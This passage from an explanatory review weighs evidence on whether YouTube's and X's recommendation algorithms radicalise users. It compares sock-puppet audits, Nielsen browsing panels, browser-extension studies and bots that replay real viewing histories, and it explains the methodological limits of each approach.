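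One study rejected several claims about YouTube, including that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise seek out. The study's data can't settle that claim because they include no real users, so they don't show what anyone would have sought out.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether a path to the Alt-right exists, while Ledwich and Zaitsev asked where most of the traffic goes. Ledwich and Zaitsev analysed only video recommendations, and both teams found that these rarely led to the most extreme channels. Ribeiro and colleagues found their paths through channel recommendations. Both teams collected their data after YouTube's changes of January 2019, so neither study can show what the system offered Caleb Cain in 2014.

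### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had no model of how users behave. They had looked at the recommendations that someone with no viewing history would see beside a sample of videos, and had drawn conclusions about people who use YouTube for years. "Whatever they measured, it's not radicalization," he wrote (quoted in Tubefilter, 2019). He and his students had spent a year on the subject and concluded that outsiders have no good way to study radicalisation quantitatively.

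Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated part of this. They wrote in their paper that a logged-in user might see different recommendations, but that it would be odd for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in and logged-out users. In a further reply to Narayanan, reported by Quartz, they pointed to conspiracy theorists complaining that YouTube was sending their traffic to Fox News. They also argued that counting recommendations is useful in itself and could inform qualitative research on radicalisation. Tubefilter quoted Zaitsev as telling FFWD that they did not really claim YouTube deradicalises people, only that it was a leap to say that it radicalises them.

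The complaints support the finding that YouTube favoured large channels, but they don't answer the objection. YouTube could favour large channels for most visitors and still recommend more conspiracy videos to someone who has watched fifty of them. McCann's *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* offers a fair compromise by rewriting the original paper's abstract so that its conclusions cover only people new to YouTube.

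The same gap affects the random walks of Ribeiro and colleagues, who warned that personalisation could reveal a completely different picture. It also affects one of two audits by Papadamou and colleagues. *How over is it?* (2020) studied videos from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Of the random walks that began at an incel video, 43.4% reached another within five steps in one set of recommendations, and 36.5% did so in a comparison set. Both sets came from YouTube's data service for developers, and the team's next audit found that the service's recommendations were not personalised.

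### Puppets with a viewing history

That next audit, *It is just a flu* (2020), gave its automated accounts different watch histories and looked for pseudoscience on topics such as COVID-19 and masks. The profile that had watched pseudoscience was recommended more of it than any other profile, on every topic except opposition to masks. So watch history, which the 2019 crawls lacked, does affect recommendations. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and reported that only YouTube promoted extreme material after an account had viewed far-right content.

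Haroon and colleagues ran a far larger audit. They trained 100,000 puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos that matched its group's political leaning, for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded the puppet's homepage and had it follow the Up Next recommendations for 20 steps, starting from one of the training videos.

The homepage recommendations closely matched the training. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. The puppets also saw some videos from the other side. Among the centrist puppets, 44% got a right-wing or very right-wing video first, and only 30% got a centrist one. The researchers take this and similar results as signs of a right-wing bias. Chandio and colleagues note that another audit, by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that YouTube leans left.

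The paths provided less evidence of a rabbit hole. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right videos jumped to 1.7 times its starting level at the first step, but by step 20 it had fallen to 1.37 times that level. The average slant of the very-right videos these puppets watched rose from +0.77 to +0.79, and the corresponding average on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues consider these changes too small to matter.

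But that average is a poor test of the charge because it covers only videos in the puppet's own category. A centrist puppet could get more and more far-right videos without its average changing.

The count of recommendations to "problematic" channels doesn't have this weakness. The share of recommendations that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Each puppet collected about 80 recommendations, so 36.1% of the puppets were recommended such a channel at least once, including 40% of the very-right group. But the lists used for this count are broad, and include socialist channels, religious conservative channels and the Intellectual Dark Web, whose most-viewed channel in the study by Ribeiro and colleagues was Joe Rogan's podcast. A puppet could therefore be counted without being recommended anything that most people would call extreme.

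### Real accounts, scripted clicks

An automated account that has watched 100 videos from one political camp resembles few real users. To avoid artificial viewing histories, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in autumn 2020 for *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026). The participants logged into their own accounts and installed a browser plug-in that recorded the recommendations. Each started from one of 24 videos, assigned at random. Some then followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, while others clicked on whatever interested them most.

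Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than everyone else when people chose what to click, but not when they followed a rule, so the difference in these sessions came from people's choices. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Further results on YouTube radicalization* (2022), had reported a small gap between liberals and conservatives that grew the longer they followed the recommendations. Without comparing free clicks with scripted ones, a reader could easily have blamed YouTube for that gap.

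In both groups, the slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations. The influence of earlier videos faded quickly, with the last two mattering most. Over a session, the recommendations covered a narrower range and drifted towards moderately conservative videos, whichever party the person supported. This pattern differs from radicalisation, in which Democrats would move left and Republicans right. It could partly reflect the political videos available on YouTube, since Brown and colleagues also say that the supply of content shapes what people encounter.

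The study covers one session per person, and its volunteers don't represent all users. It could also attribute to users an effect that the system had on them earlier. If YouTube had already made some of the Republicans more conservative between 2015 and 2020, they would have clicked on more conservative videos in 2020, and the study would have attributed the result to their own behaviour. Scripted clicks remove the influence of a person's present tastes on the session, but they don't show how those tastes formed.

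### How the auditor's choices change the result

Chandio and colleagues tested whether differences in method could explain why audits reach conflicting results. They ran audits in simultaneous pairs that differed in only one choice of method. YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical audits, so they first measured that variation, then how much more the results differed when one choice changed. They compared the popularity of the recommended videos, the variety of channels and the similarity of topics.

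The table gives the results for popularity, in millions of views. An interval that includes zero means the change made no statistically significant difference.

| What they changed | Extra difference in average views | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, after mainstream training | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Seed, after fringe training | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Training videos, with a mainstream seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
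| Training videos, with a fringe seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
| Account with its history, or with it deleted | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| Logged-in account, or browser cookies only | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Watching all of each video, or half | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching a quarter of each video, or a tenth | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |
| Depth 1, or depth 10 | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |

Changing the single seed video mattered more than replacing all 32 training videos, which fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the last couple of videos count most. This result also makes the paths that Haroon and colleagues recorded harder to interpret. Their very-right puppets started from very-right videos, so part of the apparent effect of a puppet's history may come from its seed. Their homepage results don't have this problem, because they recorded the homepage before the puppet opened the seed.

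Depth made the largest difference. The average recommendation had 13.7 million views at depth 1 and 6 million at depth 10. The variety of channels fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, equivalent to going from 24 equally common channels to about 9. An auditor who stops after one click could therefore report that YouTube promotes popular, varied videos, while one who follows the same system for ten clicks could report that it narrows people's choices.

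The login results bear on the argument with Narayanan about the 2019 crawls. A browser that keeps YouTube's cookies builds up a history even when the user is logged out, and its recommendations did not differ measurably from those of a logged-in account. Deleting the history changed the recommendations. On this evidence, the 2019 crawls were weak because they had no history, and logging into an empty account would not have fixed that.

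The null results deserve some caution because they come from only four sets of recommendations for each version, and the interval for login includes a difference of nearly a million views. Chandio and colleagues also didn't score political slant, so a cheap audit that measures popularity accurately could still misjudge slant.

### Why a path is not an effect

Even a perfectly executed audit can't show how the recommendations it records affect a person. Suppose an automated account with a history like Dana's opens a video with a slant of +0.2 and follows Up Next to one at +0.6. The slant has risen by 0.4, but the effect on Dana depends on what she would have watched that evening without Up Next.

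The puppet's path is the same whatever she would have watched without the recommendations. Perhaps her brother had mentioned a speaker at dinner, and she would have searched for him and ended up at a +0.6 video anyway. Then the recommendations made no difference to how slanted her viewing became. If her search would have led to a +0.8 video, they moderated her viewing by 0.2. They made it more slanted by 0.4 only if she would otherwise have stayed at +0.2.

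Search is a realistic alternative to recommendations. In *It is just a flu*, puppets were more likely to encounter pseudoscience in search results than in recommendations or on the homepage, for every topic except COVID-19. An auditor could have a second puppet use search, but would have to decide what it types, which depends on what Dana would type. Pairing bots with real users' histories is one way to get closer to the missing comparison.

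The click rule can also make an audit unrepresentative of real use. Haroon and colleagues say that they had their puppets always follow the recommendations and that they have no data on what real users click. If a viewer took the Up Next video half the time, only about one session in a thousand would reach depth 10, where problematic recommendations were most common. Autoplay would make long paths more likely because it plays the next video without a click, although a viewer can still close the tab.

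The main limitation of these audits is that a sock puppet has no preferences to shift. It chooses videos by a fixed rule, which stays the same after it watches 100 far-right videos, even though YouTube changes its estimate of the account's tastes and recommends different videos. An audit therefore measures what a system recommends in response to a certain behaviour. It can test whether YouTube responds to far-right viewing with more far-right videos, but not whether those videos would make anyone want more.

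### Where audits are still needed

Within that limit, an audit can be a true experiment on the software. Researchers choose each automated account's history, so if two otherwise identical groups get different recommendations, the history is the cause. Researchers don't have that control with records of real people's viewing, because people with different histories also differ in other ways.

Audits also let outsiders check a company's claims about its own system. *It is just a flu* found fewer pseudoscientific suggestions about COVID-19 than about other topics, possibly because of YouTube's measures against misinformation, though every profile still got some questionable videos. One audit can't show whether a policy worked, but repeated audits could detect a change. Haroon and colleagues set up a website that automatically publishes daily recommendations for left-wing, moderate and right-wing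 puppets. If such a record had existed in 2018, it could have shown how recommendations shifted when YouTube changed its system in 2019.

Automated accounts can also show what a platform offers a particular group. *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, looked at what YouTube recommends to young men. Researchers can also use automated accounts to look for harmful recommendations to children without exposing a child to them.

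## What can records of real people's browsing show?

Unlike sock puppets, real people have tastes that can change, and some let researchers record what they do online for months or years. These records don't show what the same people would have done without recommendations, so researchers look for patterns that should differ depending on whether recommendations caused a change.

### Pages opened and pages shown

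Suppose Dana is watching a cooking video on YouTube. YouTube recommends 20 videos beside it, two of them extremist, and she clicks on another cooking video. A browsing panel records only that she opened two cooking videos. A browser extension also records that YouTube recommended two extremist videos and that she didn't click on either. If she opens an extremist video the next day, the panel shows which page she visited before it, but not whether she clicked on a recommendation there or pasted in a link someone sent her.

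A browser extension can measure what people are shown (exposure) separately from what they view (consumption), whereas a panel measures only consumption. Panels are larger, and market-research companies such as Nielsen already run them, so researchers can obtain several years of browsing records from hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers who use an extension usually have to recruit their own volunteers, often about a thousand, and recording starts only when a volunteer installs the software. Brown and colleagues also used an extension, but they gave each participant a starting video instead of recording ordinary browsing.

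### Four years on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed Nielsen's records of 309,813 Americans' desktop browsing from January 2016 to December 2019. They labelled nearly a thousand political channels as far left, left, centre, right, far right or "anti-woke". Anti-woke channels oppose progressive ideas and politics, often while presenting themselves as apolitical. Critics had described them as a gateway to the far right.

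Each video took its channel's label. This made it practical to label millions of videos, but a channel that grew more extreme would keep its old label, and so would its viewers. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats both what channels produce and what viewers choose as part of how extreme views form.

Over the four years, far-right viewers remained a small and stable share of the people who watched political news on YouTube. If recommendations had been drawing many people to the far right, and few had been leaving, that share should have grown. However, the time people spent on far-right videos nearly doubled over the same period.

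A flat average can hide large changes in what individuals watch. Suppose a panel has 1,000 people. In January, ten of them spend 60% of their viewing time on extreme videos and the other 990 spend none, so the average is 0.6%. During the year those ten stop watching extreme videos, while ten others go from zero to 60%. In December the average is still 0.6% and there are still ten extreme viewers, but 20 people's viewing has changed sharply. If recommendations drew in the ten newcomers, and the original ten stopped because they found jobs or got bored, then the recommender caused ten large shifts while the average stayed the same.

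Because a panel follows the same people, researchers can look for this kind of movement directly. Hosseinmardi and colleagues grouped people with similar viewing into communities and tracked who moved between them. Most people stayed in the same community from one month to the next, and the researchers found no clear evidence that anti-woke channels led people to the far right. This is better evidence than the flat trend, but it doesn't show why some people moved.

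A rising trend would not have proved influence either. Suppose the average in the imaginary panel doubles to 1.2% during an election year. Recommendations could be the cause, but so could a candidate praising the channels at rallies, or creators publishing twice as often. Anti-woke viewing did grow steadily between 2016 and 2019, but the trend alone can't distinguish between causes like these.

### Sessions, routes and other websites

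Hosseinmardi and colleagues also ran three tests that did not depend on the trend over time. In a University of Pennsylvania summary with the same title as the study, the team's lab explains what each test should have found if recommendations were to blame.

If recommendations lead people towards radical videos, those videos should become more common over a session, meaning a run of nearly consecutive YouTube pages. In one test, all six types of political video became less common as sessions went on.

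This is evidence against the rabbit hole that Tufekci described, in which each video leads to a stronger one. But the share of far-right videos can also decline over a session because the data mix different kinds of session. Suppose ten people each watch three far-right videos and stop, while 90 others each play 20 music videos. Far-right videos make up 10% of the first three positions and none of the later ones, even though YouTube hasn't steered anyone. Comparing sessions of equal length would solve this problem, but it wouldn't reveal slower changes. The homepage draws on a person's whole history, so a system that had changed Dana's tastes over a year might offer her a far-right video at the start of a session.

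Another test traced how people reached the videos. The page before a far-right video was another YouTube video in 36% of cases. In nearly 55% it was an outside site, a YouTube search or the YouTube homepage. The lab takes this to mean that recommendations don't dominate. But most of the homepage consists of recommendations, so some of the 55% should be attributed to the recommender. Some of the 36% may not be, because people also follow links in video descriptions. The size of either correction is unknown because Nielsen's records don't include what was on the page.

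The remaining test compared people's YouTube viewing with their browsing elsewhere. People who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right sites. The lab reads this as a sign that they brought their tastes to YouTube, which is plausible, but people who acquired those tastes on YouTube would also take them to other sites. If Dana discovered a speaker through Up Next in March and was reading his website by May, her records for the year would contain the same pattern. The order of events would be more informative, because if she had been reading the website first, Up Next could not have introduced her to him.

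Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no evidence that recommendations systematically cause people to watch far-right videos. Their tests make it unlikely that YouTube was moving large numbers of ordinary viewers to the far right, or doing so in a single evening. The tests would be much less likely to detect a slow effect on a few people.

### What YouTube offered and what people clicked

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to collect some of the data missing from Nielsen's records. They began with a survey of 4,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov. Half were a nationally representative sample. Another 1,000 had expressed strong racial resentment or hostility towards women in an earlier survey, and the last 1,000 used YouTube several times a day or more.

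Few people watch extreme videos, so the researchers included more resentful people and heavy users than a random sample would contain. They gave these people less weight when calculating averages, to make the sample better resemble the country. Of the 4,000 people, 1,181 installed the extension, which recorded their browsing for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020.

Whenever a participant opened a YouTube video, the extension saved the recommendations beside it, usually 20, and the subscribe button, which shows whether the person already subscribed to the channel. The researchers combined lists by scholars and other experts to identify 322 "alternative" channels and 290 "extremist" ones. Joe Rogan's podcast accounted for 22% of the time people spent on alternative channels. The extremist list includes the channel of Stefan Molyneux, whose self-help video YouTube had recommended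 to Caleb Cain.

About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel, but most of them watched very little. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6%, or about seven of the 1,181 people in the sample, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. We can learn from the study that heavy extremist viewing is rare, but not much about how people become heavy viewers, because the sample included so few of them.

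Most views of alternative and extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to the channel they were watching or a similar one. Subscribers to the channel itself accounted for 61% of alternative views and 55% of extremist views. Including subscribers to similar channels raises these figures to 93% and 85%.

Outside links were also common. People came from a page outside YouTube for 52% of views of alternative videos and 47% of views of extremist videos. The figure was about 41% for both mainstream news and everything else, so the study's title makes outside links sound more distinctive than they were. The sources of some links did stand out. A visit to an alternative social media site, a category that includes Gab and 4chan, preceded 9.3% of views of extremist videos, even though few people use these sites.

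Recommendations for alternative and extremist videos appeared mainly beside videos of the same kinds. Alternative videos made up 48% of the recommendations shown beside other alternative videos. Recommendations for alternative or extremist videos were very rare beside mainstream news and ordinary videos, which made up 97% of views.

The extension also let researchers compare what people saw with what they clicked. Of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos, 54% led to alternative or extremist channels. Among the ones people clicked, the figure was 74%. If viewers had clicked at random, the two figures would have been about the same, so viewers seem to have picked out these videos. Position could explain part of the gap, since people tend to click near the top of a list. A panel would have recorded only the clicks, and someone could easily have wrongly attributed them to YouTube.

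### Counting rabbit holes

Chen and colleagues then counted how often recommendations led people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. They started with every time someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then added conditions one at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
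| She came from a less extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| She did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| She did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only one visit in 10,000 met all four conditions. When the researchers counted only visits that ended at an extremist channel, the figure was one in 50,000, and those visits came from 1% of participants.

These numbers are small, but they describe single steps that could have lasting effects. Suppose Up Next takes Dana from a cooking video to an extremist channel, and she subscribes that night and then watches 200 more of its videos. The count includes only one rabbit hole, because the 200 later views count as a subscriber watching a channel she chose.

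Recommendations to extremist channels could build an audience even if people rarely follow them. As a rough calculation, if a different 1% of people followed such a recommendation every 133 days, about 11% would have done so within four years. Only 3% of participants subscribed to an extremist channel, so recommendations could account for all of these subscribers if about a quarter of that 11% went on to subscribe.

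Nobody has measured that fraction, and a quarter may be far too high. People who watched an extremist video but did not subscribe to any extremist channel averaged 0.04 minutes of viewing a week, or about 45 seconds over 133 days. Most of them evidently didn't keep watching. But this group excludes anyone who liked what they found and subscribed, and the restaurant story is about those people.

Chen and colleagues say that their count is a lower bound and that even low rates could matter across all of YouTube's users. Nyhan told Dartmouth, his university, that YouTube was still "hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

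### Did YouTube create this audience earlier?

The study also found that people's attitudes predicted what they watched. In 2018, 851 of the participants had answered questions about racial resentment and hostile sexism, such as whether women who lose to men in fair competition tend to complain of discrimination. The researchers' model predicted 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for people with the lowest hostile sexism score, 1, and 383 minutes for those with the highest, 5. Each extra point multiplied the predicted time by about 5.6. Racial resentment did not predict viewing once the model accounted for hostile sexism.

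Although the survey came two years before the viewing, it doesn't establish that hostile people went looking for hostile videos. The objection to Brown and colleagues' study applies here too, because YouTube had been recommending videos to many of these people long before the survey. Suppose Up Next introduced Dana to an anti-feminist channel in 2016. By 2018 she subscribes to it and scores 4.5 for hostile sexism, and in 2020 she watches it for an hour a day. Her data would fit the conclusion that hostile people seek out hostile videos, even though a recommendation had introduced her to the channel.

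This objection is harder to dismiss because the survey took place in November and December 2018, weeks before YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content. It measured attitudes at the end of the period that most worried critics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have increased people's resentment, and say that they cannot make causal claims for this reason. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes a similar point about subscriptions, which suggest that preferences drive viewing but don't rule out that recommendations first introduced people to the channels.

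Participants answered the same questions again in 2020. Their scores in the two years had a correlation of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, where 1 would mean that the earlier scores perfectly predicted the later ones. So participants' attitudes relative to one another probably didn't change much. But an equal rise in everyone's scores wouldn't affect the correlation, and large changes in a few people's scores would barely affect it. The correlation also can't show how participants formed their attitudes before 2018.

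The Nielsen records begin in 2016, three years before YouTube's changes. They show no surge in the number of far-right viewers during those years, which counts against the idea that YouTube created most of this audience then. But the records don't measure attitudes, and YouTube had been optimising watch time since 2012. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to survey people before they started using YouTube, which today would mean recruiting children.

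### Angry replies on X

So far, what people watch has stood in for what they prefer. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked users of X, formerly Twitter, what they cared about and compared the answers with the users' feeds (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

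Participants completed a survey based on a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as tradition, security and protecting nature. A browser extension recorded their "Following" feed, which contains unranked posts from accounts they had chosen, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. An AI model then labelled the values each post expressed.

On X, people's Following feeds generally matched their stated values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with them. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the algorithm boosted posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and held back posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

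Suppose Dana cares a lot about nature and little about tradition. In her Following feed, 12% of posts express concern for nature and 4% express respect for tradition. In her For You feed, the figures are 6% and 9%, so the algorithm's selection matches her values less well than her Following feed does.

If 6% of all posts on X concern nature and 9% concern tradition, a feed that picked posts at random would produce the same figures, so they don't necessarily show that the algorithm has learned to provoke her. Dana chose the accounts in her Following feed, so almost any feed that adds posts from strangers will match her values less well. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants specified the values they wanted to see, and the researchers re-ranked their feeds to match. The new order had no correlation with the original one, which suggests that engagement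 ranking neither favoured nor suppressed those values.

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain the mismatch. They tracked what participants did on X for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. The posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats these posts conflicted slightly with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's algorithm weights them heavily. Suppose Dana likes 93 posts and replies angrily to seven. If each reply counts as much as 20 likes, her replies are worth 140 likes, so the system will learn more from the posts that annoyed her than from the ones she liked.

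Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as showing that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. This overstates the finding, since most of their engagement was with posts they agreed with.

The gap between the parties fits the explanation based on replies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers report that the posts the algorithm promoted were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. They say this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. But Petrova also reports that the most popular posts on the platform overall were closer to Republican values, so an algorithm that simply promoted popular posts would serve Democrats worse even if it learned nothing from their replies. Epstein was more cautious, telling 404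 Media that there might just be more right-wing content on X and that he didn't want to speculate.

The researchers also describe "runaway feedback loops" in which the mismatch keeps growing. They did not observe one. To do so, they would have had to check whether people's feeds got worse after they replied.

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, posted on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". He said that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more of the same, and that in July it had raised the weight of predicted replies fifteenfold for posts by friends, which reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a related change that month. Bier's post confirms that the mechanism existed, but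 his figure for the improvement is as hard for outsiders to check as YouTube's 70%.

The study surveyed people's values only once, so it can't show whether the feed changed them, but it does show how a system can learn the wrong thing from behaviour. If Dana keeps arguing with posts she hates, her feed could fill up with them. A log of her exposure and replies would then look much like that of someone with a growing taste for those posts, and only asking her would reveal the difference.

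Researchers also have to ask people the right question, because people who value nature may still want to know what their opponents are posting. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a more direct test on Twitter, which found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them.

### Who and what the records leave out

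Everyone in these records had agreed to take part, and some kinds of people agree less often than others. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 39% of the representative sample installed the extension, compared with 9.7% of the 1,000 people in the resentful group. Those who didn't install it may have used a browser that the extension didn't support, or may not have wanted academics to watch them browse. Even after weighting, 20% of the people with the extension were Republicans, compared with 31% of everyone surveyed. If the heaviest viewers of extreme videos refused to take part, weighting the other participants can't make up for their absence.

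The YouTube records also exclude phones, because Nielsen's data came from desktop computers and the extension used by Chen and colleagues worked only in desktop versions of Chrome and Firefox. This could make recommendations look less important than they are. Suppose Dana discovers a commentator through Up Next on her phone and later searches for him on her laptop. The laptop data would include her search but not the recommendation that led to it. All three studies covered only Americans.

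Even with longer records from every device and comparisons between closely similar people, researchers couldn't rule out confounding without random assignment. A browser extension can solve this problem if researchers use it to alter people's feeds at random as well as to record their browsing.

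## Can bots that copy real users separate the algorithm from the user?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who also did the Nielsen study, had several bots copy one real person's recorded viewing, so that YouTube had the same history for each bot. They then gave the bots different rules for choosing what to watch next.

### One history, four bots

Suppose the researchers have a run of 120 videos that Dana watched. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watch the first 60 in order. For the next 60, they split up:

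- The *control bot* watches the videos that Dana watched next.
- The *up-next bot* always takes the first recommendation beside the current video.
- The *random-sidebar bot* picks at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video.
- The *random-homepage bot* picks at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

Because watch time affects YouTube's recommendations, each bot watched a copied video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes. The researchers planned to run each comparison three times, since even identical accounts get somewhat different recommendations.

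They gave every video its channel's partisanship score, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. The average is zero and the SD is 0.08. A video counts as far right if it scores more than two SDs above zero. For each step after the split, the researchers calculated

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{rule}},$$

where $y_{\text{control}}$ is the score of the video the real person watched and $y_{\text{rule}}$ is the score of the video a rule-following bot watched.

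Suppose Dana's last 60 videos average +0.11 and the random-sidebar bot's average +0.04. Her "preference" is the difference, 0.07, or nearly one standard deviation. If the bot had averaged +0.15, the difference would be −0.04, meaning that the recommendations had taken the bot further right than Dana went.

### Finding enough far-right viewers

The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded 87,988 Americans' activity on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers cut their records into runs of 120 videos and grouped the runs by the political news they contained. About 66% of the runs were centrist and 1.12% were mostly far right, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two far-right histories.

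The researchers instead chose 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones. Of the far-right histories, 35 had low far-right viewing, 41 had medium and 17 had high. With four bots for each history and an average of 2.61 repetitions, this produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

These 125 histories, which the study calls "focal users", come from fewer than 125 people. All the far-right histories in the panel came from just 90 viewers, so the 93 must include some viewers more than once, and the evidence about far-right viewers rests on fewer people than trajectories.

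The researchers grouped the histories using only the first 60 videos. If they had used all 120, they would have tended to pick people whose last 60 videos happened to be unusually partisan, which would have widened the gap between those people and the bots.

### What the bots watched

On average, all three kinds of rule-following bot watched less partisan videos than the real users.

| Rule | Estimated gap | Gap in SDs |
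|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

These estimates come from a regression that also includes the step number and how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the person watched before the split. Going by the published formula, they are predictions for someone who had watched none of those videos, so they aren't simple averages across users.

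The gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For the up-next bot, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so someone who had watched 20 of them would have a gap 0.06 wider than someone who had watched none, if their histories were otherwise the same. The differences were small for centrist viewers, with effect sizes below 0.2 in an earlier version of Hosseinmardi and colleagues' paper.

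The gap did not grow or shrink as the bots went on, so there was no sign that recommendations were getting steadily stronger relative to what people chose. But the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap. Much of the rest could be ordinary variation from one video to the next, though some viewers could also have received recommendations that were harsher than their own choices.

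A general pull to the left could also have produced the gap for far-right viewers, but it wouldn't explain why Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar moderating effect when they repeated their experiment with far-left histories. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran 360 bots at around the same time and found that political recommendations to new accounts were mostly centrist or left-wing. They also found that YouTube drew bots away from both extremes, though more strongly from the far right.

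The researchers also tested whether subscriptions changed the results, since these had accounted for most of the extremist viewing in the study by Chen and colleagues. They had the bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribe to the three channels each person visited most, and the results were very similar.

### After a change of taste

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly recommendations change when someone stops watching far-right videos. Their bots copied either 30 or 120 videos from 44 far-right histories before switching to the history of a randomly chosen centrist user. They defined YouTube's "forgetting time" as the number of videos a bot watched after the switch before its recommendations looked like those for a moderate viewer with no far-right history.

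Sidebar recommendations became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, whether the bot had copied 30 far-right videos or 120. The average homepage recommendation did too, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly when the far-right history was longer. In the university's summary of the study, Hosseinmardi attributes this difference to the sidebar depending more on the current video and the homepage more on a person's tastes. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the last couple of videos matter most for sidebar recommendations.

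Ibrahim and colleagues reported a much faster change. Their far-right bots escaped to another political category after an average of 1.2 videos, even though the study measured the homepage. The difference comes at least partly from how the study defined escape. It counted a bot as having escaped once recommendations from the new category outnumbered those from the old one and continued to do so. A homepage with eleven centrist videos and nine far-right ones would meet that definition but still look very different from a moderate viewer's.

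The kind of videos someone switches to may also matter. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) found that watching videos that debunk conspiracy theories reduced the misinformation YouTube recommended.

In all these tests, the bots kept watching the new kind of video whatever YouTube recommended. If Dana were losing interest in far-right videos, she might still click on one of the few left on her homepage, and that click could lead YouTube to recommend more. The forgetting time measures how quickly the system adjusts after a user's viewing has changed, not how easily a person could make that change.

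### A remainder called preference

In the same university summary, Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi describes the gap as users' "intrinsic preference" for partisan videos compared with what the algorithm recommends. But the gap is what a person watched minus what a bot watched under one particular rule, so it includes everything that rule failed to reproduce. For Dana, that means her taste, but also links from her brother, a week of dramatic news and a flatmate using her account.

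The remainder also includes the effect of Dana choosing among recommendations. Suppose three of the 30 videos in her sidebar score 0.20 and the other 27 score 0.02. The random-sidebar bot picks a harsh video one time in ten, so it averages

$$0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.038.$$

Dana picks a harsh one half the time and averages 0.11. Her preference score is therefore about 0.07, as in the earlier example.

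Suppose that without the sidebar Dana would never have come across the harsh videos, so she would have watched only videos scoring 0.02. The recommendations would then have raised her average by 0.09, yet the study's calculation would count them as moderating her viewing. The increase depended on both her taste and the sidebar, so it can't be divided neatly between her and YouTube.

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), two of whom were on the bot team, had 600 simulated users choose among 600 items on five political topics, ranging from far left to far right. Among users who started with a far-right item and then picked recommendations at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users instead picked according to their tastes, they chose extreme items no more often than they would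 have without a recommender. The recommender worked the same way in both cases, so the rule a bot uses to choose what to click can change the conclusion.

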